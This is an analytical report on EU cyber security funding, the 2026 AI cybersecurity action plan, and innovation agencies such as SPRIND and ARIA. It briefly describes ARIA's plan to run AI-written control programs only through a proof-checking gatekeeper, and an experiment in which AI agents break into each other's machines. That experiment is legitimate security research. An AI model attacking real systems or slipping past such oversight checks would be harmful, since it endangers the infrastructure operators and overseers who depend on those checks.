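The EU owns very little of its cyber defence, unlike in health, where HERA buys vaccines and keeps factories on standby. In cyber security, the EU pays companies, universities and national agencies to develop and install tools, and it passes laws that make others spend their own money. In July 2026 the European Commission added an action plan on AI. Two months later, the EU's auditors reported that an alert system meant to detect attacks across borders was not yet working.

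### Where the money goes

Digital Europe, the programme that helps organisations adopt digital tools, is the EU's main source of cyber security funding. Its cyber security budget for 2021–2027 is €1.4 billion, according to Eunews' *Cybersecurity* (2026), which quotes the auditors' report. That averages €200 million a year, or about 44 cents for each of the EU's 450 million people.

The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (ECCC) manages grants from Digital Europe and Horizon Europe. It evaluates proposals, signs grant agreements and oversees projects. Its governing board adopted the centre's first Digital Europe work programme in March 2025, covering the years to 2027, and amended it that June and October (ECCC Governing Board, 2026). The centre can therefore redirect some money before the next EU budget starts in 2028.

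The Commission expects to invest about €200 million in AI for cyber security, and in protecting AI systems themselves, by the end of 2027. The money comes from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. The Commission describes the investment as already under way, so the action plan did not add €200 million to the EU budget. Part of the research money will go to three large Horizon Europe projects, due to start at the end of 2026, to develop AI that detects attacks, responds to them and repairs the damage. The EU also buys stakes in young companies through the European Innovation Council's fund. Cyber security and AI firms are to receive part of a €100 million investment in strategic defence technology.

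### The plan of July 2026

*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* explains why the Commission acted. A major vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, where brokers trade in flaws, but AI can produce a working attack in minutes or hours for the price of the computing power. Only the most valuable flaws sell for that much, but cheaper attacks would still make it worthwhile for criminals to go after smaller targets, such as a town hospital.

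The central judgement in the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is that "AI-enabled vulnerability discovery is advancing faster than AI-assisted remediation", which favours attackers. Anthropic's growing backlog of unpatched open-source flaws supports this judgement.

The plan contains nine key actions:

| Action | Who leads it | Due | What it involves |
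|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on AI-powered attacks | ENISA | From the third quarter of 2026 | Advice to organisations |
| Better handling of vulnerability reports | Commission, member states, ENISA and industry | From the third quarter of 2026 | Cooperation, with no target |
| Blueprint for access to restricted models | Commission, with ENISA | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Guidance, with no new duties for AI companies |
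| Testing platform | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Shared test systems; participants cover their own costs |
| Open-source campaign | ENISA | Fourth quarter of 2026 | A pilot with voluntary sponsors |
| Grand Challenge on remediation | Commission, with the ECCC and ENISA | Fourth quarter of 2026 | A launch, with no prize money announced in the plan |
| Training for security staff | Commission, member states and industry | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Courses on using AI |
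| Time on EU-backed AI supercomputers | Commission and member states | No date | An aim, with no set amount |
| Capacity to evaluate AI models | Commission | 2027 | A call for proposals |

Five of the nine are due in the fourth quarter of 2026, and it isn't yet clear which of them will be on time. Meeting the deadline may also help defenders little at first, because the Grand Challenge and the open-source campaign only have to start by then.

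The plan consists mostly of recommendations that nobody has to follow. The Commission "strongly encourages" governments to scan for flaws, asks operators to patch faster and invites companies to sponsor open-source projects. A policy paper of this kind can't create legal duties, and legislation would probably take longer than the 9 to 12 months in which ENISA expects open-weight models to catch up. Guidance can be issued sooner, but the Commission set no targets for judging whether it had worked, such as a maximum time for hospitals to install urgent patches.

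### A contest for the whole repair job

In a May 2026 open letter, researchers called for a European Grand Challenge in AI and security. The Commission cites the letter to support its view that Europe has plenty of expertise, but that its AI security tools are fragmented, poorly tested in real working conditions and far from widespread use.

The Commission wants the Grand Challenge to produce an AI system that helps security teams with the entire remediation process. Companies and researchers would work with open-source communities and critical infrastructure operators, test promising tools in realistic conditions and eventually make them available across Europe. This plan goes further than DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which scored patches but did not assess whether anyone installed them.

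The wider aim makes sense because writing the patch may be a small part of the delay. Suppose a hospital's software supplier takes two days to confirm a flaw, four to write a patch and ten to test it, and the hospital takes another 44 days to install it. A tool that writes patches instantly would cut the total from 60 days to 56, while one that halves testing and installation time would cut it to 33. General-purpose coding agents already write many correct patches, so public money would probably achieve more in testing and installation, where a tool has to work out which machines need the update and whether it will break anything.

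The contest's rules could reward this. Infrastructure operators could provide copies of their systems, and the organisers could measure the time from the first report of a flaw to the last patched machine and deduct points for each update that broke something. A tool that quickly patched 95 of 100 machines would then score worse than one that took slightly longer but patched them all.

Much also depends on what the Commission means by a "Grand Challenge". It has already used the name for a competition that awarded a consortium called EUROPA time on European supercomputers to build an open-source AI model. If the Commission again chooses one consortium based on its proposal, it will lose the direct comparison between approaches that DARPA's contest provided.

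DARPA's contest took two years from launch to final. On the same schedule, a European contest launched in December 2026 would finish at the end of 2028, long after open-weight models should have caught up. Short rounds every few months would let hospitals start using the parts that work, such as a tool for testing updates, before the final.

### Access to models, and places to test them

The Blueprint is the Commission's response to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI deciding for themselves which defenders get their strongest models. ENISA waited five months for access to Mythos. The Commission accepts that safety can justify restrictions but complains that the companies often don't explain how they choose.

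Under the Blueprint, the Commission and ENISA will recommend criteria for different kinds of applicant, including government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers. They will also set out how to identify eligible organisations, how these should protect their access, and how AI companies can tell Europeans early about planned access programmes. A French water company could then begin negotiations with criteria that the supplier had already seen.

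The supplier could still refuse. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission demand access to the most advanced general-purpose models, but only to assess their risks, not to get one for the water company. But a supplier that followed the Blueprint could cite that as evidence that it manages misuse responsibly, because the EU's code of practice for such models mentions gradual release as one way to reduce risk.

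The Commission also promises contingency measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws a model, as happened with Mythos 5 in June 2026. These will help only if operators have already tried a replacement. The Commission will explore buying access jointly with member states, which might secure better prices and notice periods, but no contract can override a US export order. According to the European Outdoor Group, a trade body, members of the European Parliament broadly agreed in a debate on the plan that Europe must depend less on outsiders. The Commission estimates that frontier AI will need hundreds of billions of euros in investment, far beyond the scale of this plan.

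Operators could try replacement models on the testing platform, which will include cyber ranges (simulated networks where mistakes don't harm real equipment). A hospital could check whether a model can patch a copy of its network without disconnecting the patient monitors. ENISA would combine the results from many participants so that other hospitals could learn from them.

However, participants have to supply their own model access and tools and pay their own costs. A large power company can do that, but a small hospital probably can't. The European Commission's summary, *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), names health among the sectors the platform should help. Paying for a few small hospitals to take part would make the results more useful to the organisations that most need advice.

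The separate evaluation capacity will examine the dangers of AI models. Its staff would ask whether a model could help a criminal break into the hospital, and whether the developer's safeguards would prevent it. The EU's code of practice already tells developers to use qualified independent evaluators, but most of the leading ones are outside the EU. The new capacity must cover cyber security, and the Commission also expects it to give early warnings about risks in biotechnology.

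The Commission plans to establish the new evaluation body in 2027. Other companies may have built models that match Mythos by then, so the evaluators may not be ready in time to warn Europe about the first of them. Some member states already have expertise in evaluation, and relying on their teams at first would be faster than waiting for the new body.

### Engineers for open-source projects

Open-source software is the Commission's first target for faster patching because nearly all software contains some. The Commission cites a report by the security company Black Duck, in which 89% of codebases in the energy sector and 88% in healthcare had at least one high- or critical-risk vulnerability. These figures may overstate how many products an attacker could break into, because some of the flaws may be in code that the product never uses.

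ENISA will list open-source components that critical infrastructure relies on and match their maintainers with sponsors. Governments, companies and EU bodies can volunteer to lend skilled people or provide AI tools. ENISA will also publish a catalogue of AI services that help with patching. Governments can ask for scans from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private security firms that the EU pays to be available in a crisis.

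Between late May and early November 2026, Anthropic reported about 150 open-source flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23, leaving about 127 unpatched each week. If each fix takes an engineer two days, keeping up would require roughly 50 more full-time engineers, costing €5 million a year at €100,000 each. If each fix takes a week, the cost would be nearly €13 million a year. Both estimates are small compared with the €200 million a year that Digital Europe has for cyber security, but they exclude the existing backlog and flaws reported by anyone else.

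Money alone wouldn't close the gap, because maintainers need time to trust a new engineer before accepting their changes. Companies also have most reason to sponsor components they use themselves, so a little-known library inside an old hospital system may attract no sponsor. The Commission says the pilot will inform its planned Open Source Maintenance Instrument, which could pay for the components that sponsors pass over.

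### How law creates customers for defence

Most companies that need to fix their software will never receive an EU grant, but the Cyber Resilience Act gives them a reason to spend their own money on it. The Act applies to software and connected devices sold in the EU, from office routers to accounting programs. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their products have had to report it, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From December 11, 2027, they will also have to design products securely and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years.

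Suppose a router manufacturer saves €300,000 a year by not patching its older models, while its customers bear the cost of any break-ins. If regulators have a 10% chance each year of catching the company and would fine it €5 million, the expected fine is €500,000 a year, so patching is cheaper. If the chance is only 3%, the expected fine falls to €150,000 and ignoring the law is cheaper. The Act's effect on security therefore depends on how many inspectors national authorities hire, which the action plan does not address.

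The Act should also help open-source maintainers by bringing them more patches along with reports of flaws. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component will have to report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. Maintainers who don't make money from their open-source project do not have the duties of a manufacturer.

The Act's benefits will arrive slowly because the duty to provide updates generally doesn't cover devices sold before December 2027, many of which will stay in use for a decade or more. The Act also excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so it covers a hospital's routers but not its scanners. Manufacturers have to report only the flaws that attackers are already using, not the much larger number that AI tools find before attackers do. The Commission nevertheless wants ENISA to prepare its vulnerability database and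 reporting platform for more traffic.

The NIS2 directive covers the organisations that use the software. It requires those in 18 sectors, including energy, health and water, to manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents. They must also consider their suppliers' security, which gives a hospital group, for example, a reason to choose the supplier that patches fastest. The action plan urges these organisations to install patches more quickly, and the remaining member states to put the directive into national law.

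Neither law funds the work it requires. If a hospital has one technician and cannot afford another, a legal duty to patch faster may only put it in breach of the law. Member states can exchange part of the emergency help they are entitled to from the Cybersecurity Reserve for preventive work, such as vulnerability scans and mock attacks, with advice on patching. But someone at the hospital still has to install the patches. National health budgets could pay for a technician to do this, perhaps one shared between several small hospitals.

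The United Kingdom is outside both laws, although British manufacturers must follow the Cyber Resilience Act for products they sell in the EU.

### What the auditors found

In September 2026, the European Court of Auditors published a special report on how the EU detects and responds to major cyber incidents. According to Eunews, George-Marius Hyzler, who led the audit, acknowledged progress in building a framework for cooperation but said the EU was not yet working as effectively as it should.

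The European Cybersecurity Alert System is meant to connect national and cross-border centres that look for signs of attack. If criminals broke into a port's computers in one country, the system could warn ports elsewhere before the criminals reached them. The auditors found that the system was not yet operational. They examined two cross-border hubs, ATHENA and ENSOC, and Eunews reports that procurement delays had kept both from starting work. The system also lacked cooperation agreements, a common way of classifying information and the technical standards it needed.

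Slow procurement is a particular problem for defences against AI-amplified attacks. If a hub specifies its detection software two years before receiving it, the software will be designed for attacks that are two years old. Contracts could instead specify what the software has to detect and require the supplier to keep updating it. Hospitals and ministries will also need to be able to buy the tools from the Grand Challenge before those tools become outdated.

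New equipment alone would not make countries share what they know. The EU has two networks for serious incidents, one of national technical teams (CSIRTs) and one of officials who manage cyber crises (EU-CyCLONe). A 2025 EU plan set out responsibilities in a crisis, but nobody has formally defined how the two networks should work together. National security laws also limit what countries can share. Hyzler warned that without timely information, "networks and mechanisms lose much of their added value".

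The auditors also found overlaps between ENISA and the Commission's Cyber Situation Centre, which both monitor threats. ENISA has a role in six of the action plan's nine key actions, and ending the duplication could free some staff for that work.

The Court also criticised checks on who receives the money. Some organisations that win EU cyber grants pass part of the money on to others. These grant holders must assess who owns and controls the recipients, but the ECCC doesn't verify their assessments. The auditors warn that this could expose sensitive infrastructure, data and security technology.

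For example, an agency might divide a €5 million grant among 100 small security firms. If five were hiding a hostile foreign owner, checking ten firms at random would give the ECCC a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five, and checking 30 would give it an 84% chance. Checking every firm would delay small grants, so the ECCC could start with those that handle operational data or have access to critical systems.

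The Commission welcomed the report and promised to examine its recommendations. It pointed to its proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act, which would strengthen ENISA's ability to help countries monitor threats and respond to incidents. A stronger ENISA could improve the flow of information, but it would not speed up the hubs' purchasing or show the ECCC who owns the firms it indirectly funds.

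## SPRIND, ARIA and the Sovereign Tech Agency

Slow procurement has delayed more than just the EU's cross-border alert hubs. Germany and Britain have tried to avoid it by giving some public funders more freedom in how they spend. Germany's SPRIND and Britain's ARIA fund risky research and can drop projects that disappoint, and some reformers want the EU to copy this model. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays people to maintain existing open-source software.

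### How the DARPA model works

Most public research funders ask a panel of experts to score proposals, then pay for those with the highest scores, so an unusual idea that divides reviewers rarely gets funded. DARPA, which the US government founded in 1958, leaves much more of the decision to a programme manager, hired from a university or a company, usually for three to five years. The manager picks a problem, argues for a budget and chooses several teams to tackle the problem in different ways.

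Each team has milestones to meet. For example, a manager might give five teams a year to build drone software that hired hackers can't take over. If two teams fail, the manager can move their money to the other three, and if all five fail, the manager can end the programme. Managers soon leave, so they have little career reason to keep a failing programme going. But they often leave before anyone knows whether their work made a lasting difference.

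HACMS, a real DARPA programme, resembled this example. Ammann recounts in *Safeguarded AI* that formally verified components, such as the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS and later headed the DARPA office behind the AI Cyber Challenge, now runs ARIA.

DARPA also has an obvious customer in the US military. SPRIND and ARIA have copied much of DARPA's model, but no ministry is waiting to buy what they produce.

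### SPRIND and its contest for antiviral drugs

SPRIND, the German Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, is a company in Leipzig that the federal government founded in December 2019 and wholly owns. It had about €220 million to spend in 2024, according to an evaluation led by the research institute Fraunhofer ISI. The government (Bundesregierung) attached the evaluation to its answer to parliament, *Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (2026).

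SPRIND mostly relies on people to submit ideas, on any subject and at any time of year, whereas DARPA starts from a problem. By autumn 2024 SPRIND had received about 2,100 ideas and awarded validation contracts to 90 of them. These contracts typically pay for six to nine months of work to check whether an idea could work. In 2024 a contract could be worth up to €221,000. Above that, EU law requires a Europe-wide tender, which someone other than the inventor might win.

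This openness means that defensive technologies compete for funding with projects in every other field. By April 2026, energy projects had received 26% of SPRIND's funding, medical projects 24% and software projects 4%. Germany also has a separate agency for security research, the Cyberagentur, whose *No More Blind Trust in Software* (2026) describes a programme to make software security measurable and comparable.

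SPRIND also runs contests, called challenges, in which it sets the goal itself. Its first was for broad-spectrum antivirals, drugs that work against many viruses. Doctors could use such a drug in the first weeks of an outbreak, long before a vaccine is available. SPRIND received 45 proposals and chose nine teams. After each year, a jury decided which teams would continue. The sums below come from SPRIND's *Broad-Spectrum Antivirals*.

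| Stage | Start | Teams | Maximum per team | Maximum in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2021 | 9 | €0.7 million | €6.3 million |
| 2 | November 2022 | 6 | €1.5 million | €9 million |
| 3 | November 2023 | 4 | €2.5 million | €10 million |

The contest therefore cost at most €25.3 million, not counting SPRIND's own staff. Paying all nine teams for three years would have cost up to €42.3 million. Dropping teams early saved up to 40%, but risked losing a team that would have succeeded later.

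The finalists took different approaches. SPRIND's *10 Million Euros for Developing New, Breakthrough Drugs Against Viral Infections* (2023) describes one team that folds DNA into half-shells that trap viruses, and another that strengthens airway mucus so that viruses stick to it, which might also make patients less infectious. The other two teams use molecules that attack or silence genetic material. As in the AI Cyber Challenge, the funder didn't have to pick one approach in advance.

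All four finalists won in October 2024. To finish, each had to demonstrate a proof of concept suited to its stage of development, which is still far from an approved drug. Three of the contest's teams had founded companies by November 2023, but these still need investors, who need to expect sales. SPRIND has therefore called for an advance market commitment, a form of pull funding in which governments promise to buy any antiviral that meets a published specification, whoever makes it.

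SPRIND can't make that promise on the scale required. It announced a second contest, for drugs that stop people from passing a virus on (BIO.NRW, *Challenge „Transmission-Blocking Antivirals“*), but the government's April 2026 breakdown of SPRIND's funding did not include it. In the United States, BARDA raised its prize for broad-spectrum antivirals to $150 million in August, roughly five times the cost of SPRIND's contest (BARDA, 2026).

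SPRIND also ran a contest for detecting faked images, which criminals can use for fraud. In the first round, it offered 12 teams up to €350,000 each (SPRIND, *Combating Digital Deception*, 2024). The contest, which has since ended, accounts for less than 1% of SPRIND's funding, and the antivirals contest for about 3%.

### What SPRIND's legal freedoms changed

SPRIND began with much less freedom than DARPA. To support an invention for several years, it had to create a wholly state-owned subsidiary and lend it money. EU rules on state aid barred these subsidiaries from doing business, so they couldn't sell even a test product. An inventor who wanted the technology back had to pay several times the loan. The evaluation judged subsidiaries a rather unsuitable way to fund breakthroughs, although it found they could be useful for building complex technical infrastructure.

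The SPRIND Freedom Act, in force since December 30, 2023, lets the agency buy shares in existing companies alongside private investors, make loans that convert into shares, and give grants. SPRIND needs the finance ministry's consent only for stakes above 25%, and as of June 2026 it had never had to request it. The research ministry supervises SPRIND's procedures and how economically it spends, but doesn't review its choice of projects in advance.

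Fraunhofer ISI's *Evaluation of the technical supervision of the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovations* describes a second review, required by the Act, of whether even this limited supervision is worthwhile. According to members of parliament, it concludes that the supervision brings no recognisable extra benefit. The government has responded by drafting principles for how the ministry and SPRIND should work together.

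SPRIND's contests use another legal form, pre-commercial procurement, in which the state buys research as a service. Teams keep their patents, but SPRIND can demand a free licence to use the results. It gains further rights if a team goes bankrupt or never brings its invention to market. These further rights are valuable for defensive technologies, because a government could otherwise pay for an antiviral that its owner then abandons for lack of customers.

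### ARIA changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, started work in 2023 with an initial budget of £800 million. The law that created it exempts it from freedom-of-information requests and from the usual procurement rules. Its programme directors do much the same job as DARPA's managers.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that AI could control something like a power grid under a mathematical guarantee. An AI system would write a control program and a proof that the program met a specification, such as an upper limit on the risk of a blackout. A "gatekeeper" would let the program run only if the proof was valid. Dalrymple hoped that if this worked, governments and companies might agree to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

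ARIA planned to pay one non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the specialised AI. It had already funded a first phase, in which up to five teams spent three and a half months preparing full proposals. In late 2025, shortly before applications for the main award closed, Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose no team, because paying a dedicated team to develop the AI seemed much less valuable than when the programme began. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) recounts that the chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" and that the chief executive agreed on a call.

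The main reason was that the last four or five general-purpose models had each been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and ordinary commercial development would probably soon produce the skills that ARIA was about to pay for. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, says a second reason was that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme had also rested on the hypothesis that companies might not release high-risk, dual-use AI openly. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* calls that hypothesis falsified.

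ARIA moved the £18 million into open-source tools for producing and checking proofs. It also let existing projects on physical systems such as energy networks finish, but cancelled a second round of funding for them and focused on cyber security instead. One early idea was a formally verified firewall for the connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control centres. These connections used to run over private wires but now often cross the internet.

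Some of the new tools would let many AI agents work on one large proof in parallel. Others would help people check a specification for hidden assumptions and missing cases. These may matter more, because checking specifications still depends on people.

A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* sets out the current rules. Teams build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team then attacks each finished system. These attacks are a good safeguard against wasted money because they can expose flaws that the specification doesn't cover. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and may decide to fund none of them.

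Few funders would have cancelled their own £18 million award so close to the deadline. The decision wasted some of the applicants' work and may make researchers slower to apply next time. But carrying on would have cost far more, and a specialised model could have been out of date before the programme ended. European funders could learn from this that commercial models quickly overtake specialised AI, while tests, specifications and proof-checking tools become more useful as the models improve.

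### Why maintaining open-source software is defence

Fixing a widely used free software component can protect every product that contains it. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in log4j, a free tool that Java programs use to record events. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record one specially written line of text. Companies and governments around the world depended on log4j, and a handful of volunteers maintained it.

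Overworked volunteers can also become targets. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent improvements to XZ Utils, a free compression tool that one exhausted volunteer maintained. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to publish new versions, and in early 2024 released two that contained a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it after noticing that logins took half a second longer than they should. A second trusted maintainer, paid to review changes, might have caught the backdoor before release.

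SPRIND founded the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022 to pay for this kind of work, and the fund became the Sovereign Tech Agency in 2024. It contracts maintainers to fix old bugs, write tests and review security, among other jobs, without requiring an invention. It has also added a fellowship that pays maintainers directly. By late 2024 it had committed more than €23 million to about 60 projects, an average of just under €400,000 each. GNOME, a desktop for Linux computers, received €1 million and FFmpeg about €158,000. The fund also paid for work on log4j and curl.

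That comes to roughly €11 million a year. Keeping up with the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported between May and November 2026 would cost an estimated €5 million to €13 million a year, so a single national fund is already about the right size. However, much of its money pays for useful work other than patching, and other companies also report flaws.

There is little evidence yet of how much safer the funded software has become. Fraunhofer ISI's evaluation of SPRIND did not cover the fund. A list of completed contracts shows that maintainers did the work, but not how many attacks that work prevented. The curl and FFmpeg projects struggled with flaw reports after receiving German funding, which suggests that a contract for a fixed set of tasks doesn't solve a permanent shortage of people.

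The agency could measure its effect fairly cheaply. It could record how long each project takes to release a fix for a reported flaw, before and after funding, and compare the change with that in similar projects that applied but were not funded. It could also count how many people in each project can publish a new version if the main maintainer falls ill. ENISA's open-source campaign, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, will need the same measurements.

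### Speed from call to payment

Horizon Europe's founding regulation allows up to five months from a call's deadline to tell applicants the result, and up to eight months from the same deadline to sign the grant. The first payment comes after signing. Applicants also need time to write the proposal and usually have to find partners in at least two other countries.

SPRIND's antivirals contest was quicker. *Challenge on Antiviral Agents Enters Stage 2* dates the call to summer 2021, and the teams started work in November. That is at most about five months, including the time they spent writing their proposals. This compares one real contest with a legal maximum, so it probably exaggerates the difference. Still, three months matter when open-weight models may catch up within a year. A security tool that had to wait eight months for its grant would lose most of that year before work on it began.

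Legal freedom doesn't guarantee speed. Negotiations over SPRIND's subsidiaries usually took six to nine months, about as long as Horizon Europe's whole procedure. SPRIND is also struggling to keep up with the ideas it receives. It received 686 in 2025, up from 447 the year before, and by the end of May 2026 it had finished assessing only 123 of the 297 that arrived in the first quarter. ARIA's first cyber security call closed on July 1, 2026, and in early December ARIA was still promising on its website to name the winners in the coming months, although teams can start before an announcement.

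### Small budgets, missing buyers and failed projects

SPRIND's budget is tiny beside DARPA's, which is around $4 billion a year. This matters less for software than for drugs. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge paid out less than $30 million in prizes and produced seven working systems, whereas HERA is spending €225 million, roughly SPRIND's entire 2024 budget, to take influenza vaccines through clinical trials. An agency of SPRIND's size can find out which antiviral ideas deserve a trial, but it needs other funders to pay for the trials themselves.

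The lack of a buyer is harder to fix. Private investors back products they expect someone to buy. In a December 2025 survey, SPRIND's projects reported raising about €2.80 of private money for each public euro, but investors may well follow SPRIND into batteries or computer chips and still avoid a drug for a virus that nobody has caught yet. For defensive technologies, a health ministry or HERA would have to say early on what it would buy and at what price. A cyber agency could do the same for a verified firewall.

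Little is known about SPRIND's results. In the same survey, 162 of 235 teams replied, and half of those had some revenue, totalling about €71 million in 2025. Nobody can tell how much of that they would have earned without SPRIND. The evaluation did not assess individual projects, and several of the measures that SPRIND reports to its board count activity, such as the number of ideas received. Another measure is the share of ideas that SPRIND itself considers potential breakthroughs. The target is 3%, and in early 2026 the agency reported 14%, which could mean that the ideas were better or that SPRIND judged them more generously.

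The German government refuses to judge SPRIND by financial return alone, because breakthroughs can take many years to pay off. That is a fair reason not to demand profits after five years, but it doesn't justify collecting so little data. SPRIND seems to have accepted this, since contracts signed from 2026 require companies to keep reporting after the funding ends.

Critics could also point to the failure rate. Of the 314 projects that SPRIND had funded by April 2026, it found that 172 (55%) could not realise their breakthrough potential, and gave them no further money. This is not alarming for a funder of risky ideas, because if most projects succeeded, private investors would probably have paid for them already. The cost of each failure is what matters, and an unsuccessful validation contract costs at most a couple of hundred thousand euros.

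Outside its contests, SPRIND has cut off only three projects for missing milestones and breaking their contracts, and all three continued without its money. The number is low partly because SPRIND's contracts are short, so it can let them run out. But as it buys more shares in companies and makes longer commitments, it will have to end projects deliberately, as ARIA did, and explain the lost money to a minister.

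## Whether defence can outpace offence: the evidence compared

SPRIND and ARIA can drop projects that fail, but even a successful project can leave defenders worse off if attackers gain more from the same advance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, concluded that when both sides invest more at the same time, attackers often benefit first and defenders later.

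Their simplest example is a wall along a border. If a country can afford to wall only half the border, an invader can go round the end. A complete wall costs twice as much but is far more than twice as useful, because it leaves no gap. In 1940 Germany attacked France through such a gap, where the fortifications of the Maginot Line did not reach.

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to undiscovered software flaws. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so attackers can use nearly everything they find. When both search thoroughly, they find many of the same flaws, and attackers can't use the ones defenders have already fixed.

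### A thousand flaws

Suppose a country's software contains 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have a chance *p* of finding any one of them. Defenders fix a share *r* of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. Attackers can use a flaw if they find it and defenders have not both found and fixed it:

usable flaws = 1000 × p × (1 − r × p)

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find in time (r = 1) | Usable flaws if they fix 40% in time (r = 0.4) |
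|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 96 |
| 50% | 250 | 400 |
| 90% | 90 | 576 |

The middle column follows Garfinkel and Dafoe's own model, in which defenders fix everything they find. There, better search tools help attackers at first, then defenders. In the right-hand column, better tools keep helping attackers all the way to p = 1, because the number of usable flaws peaks at p = 1/(2r), which is at least 1 when defenders fix no more than half of what they find (r ≤ 0.5).

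This simplification counts all flaws equally, although one that exposes a hospital's patient records matters more than fifty that crash a photo viewer. It also ignores the new flaws that programmers add every week, the attacks that need only a stolen password, and the systems where an intruder must combine several flaws to get in.

It also assumes that the two sides search independently. People who use similar AI tools will probably find many of the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe expect to favour defenders. But the overlap helps defenders little if patching is slow. If both sides found the same 900 flaws and defenders fixed 40% of them in time, attackers would still have 540, compared with 576 in the table.

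### How much defenders fix in time

The share of flaws fixed in time varies widely. It is probably high for Firefox, which updates automatically, but by November 2026 maintainers had patched only about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported to them.

Even professional IT providers are slow to install patches. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) describes an ENISA survey of companies that run IT systems for other organisations. Of these, 45% took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, and 43% had not carried out a security assessment in a year. Each slow provider leaves all its customers exposed. Another ENISA study, reported by it-daily, found that public administrations also often need more than three months to install patches.

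Official scores can hide how hard organisations find it to manage supplier risks. ENISA gives EU countries an average of about 90 out of 100 for how their important organisations manage these risks, yet 37% of the organisations in its survey named them as the hardest part of the NIS2 directive to deal with.

Attackers are much faster than defenders. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, published by the security team that serves the EU institutions, cites a Google estimate that the average time to exploit a newly disclosed flaw has fallen to minus seven days, meaning that attackers typically strike before a patch exists. The average covers only exploited flaws, and a few very early attacks can pull it down, so it doesn't mean that every flaw is dangerous a week before disclosure. For the flaws it covers, quick patching comes too late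 for the first victims. Protecting them requires finding the flaw earlier or having a second barrier, such as a sandbox.

Even if attackers needed as long as three months to exploit each flaw, 45% of the surveyed providers would still be too late, so *r* could be at most 0.55 across those providers. In the model, better search tools would then start to favour defenders only once both sides could find 91% of all flaws.

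None of this proves that cyberattacks are already doing much more damage. ENISA kept its threat level for the EU at "substantial" for the two years to July 2026, although it has not yet included the effect of AI. Most of the incidents it recorded in 2025 had ideological motives and limited impact, according to Infobae. But ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, thinks defenders are losing in the short term, according to HeadTopics' *Enisa 2026*. He also believes the EU could cope with a large attack on several countries at once.

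### Organisations that barely defend themselves

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that defenders keep investing. Murphy and Stone argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) that many don't. They call these defenders "trailing-edge organizations", meaning firms with old software, few security staff and slow patching. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor login.

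Neglecting security can be rational while attacks depend on scarce human skill. Suppose breaking into a small clinic costs a criminal €3,000 in time and brings in €1,000 on average. Criminals have no reason to attack, so the clinic saves money by ignoring security. If AI cuts the cost of the attack to €200, the clinic becomes a profitable target even though nothing about it has changed. Murphy and Stone expect many firms to spend more on defence only after attackers have hurt them.

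This forecast rests on economic reasoning, not on a measured rise in attacks on small firms. The threat of prison will deter some criminals, and attackers still need to get paid, however cheap the attack. But attacks are getting cheaper, and the patching surveys support the premise that many organisations are easy targets.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) is less pessimistic. It reviews nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and finds no single answer to whether AI will favour one side. Attackers choose the target and the moment, and a failed attempt usually does them little harm, while a defender's faulty update can stop a hospital working. However, defenders design the network and can watch everything on it. They can also run a large AI model on their own machines, while an intruder's software often has to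 stay small and quiet to avoid detection.

Lohn's main disagreement with Murphy and Stone is over who will benefit from AI defences. Lohn expects AI to help small organisations more than large ones that already employ skilled teams, because much of the work is tedious rather than difficult. One US government guide to securing information systems runs to almost 500 pages, and AI could carry out many of its instructions. Murphy and Stone doubt that the organisations most in need will adopt such tools in time. The evidence on patching favours Murphy and Stone for now, because many organisations take months to install a finished patch, which is easier than introducing an AI system.

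Lohn also points out that installing updates has usually taken much longer than writing them, so AI could help most by testing whether an update is safe. Until then, defenders can disconnect systems they can't protect. In 2026, several EU governments took websites offline because of a flaw in PHP, a widely used web programming language. This keeps attackers out but also prevents the public from using the service.

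### AI attackers against AI defenders

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) directly tested the balance between offence and defence by running attacking and defending AI agents at the same time. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable computers. Each team had one agent to protect its own machine and another to break into its opponent's. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

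| Result | Teams that achieved it, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Broke into the other machine | 13 (28.3%) |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 (54.3%) |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 (23.9%) |
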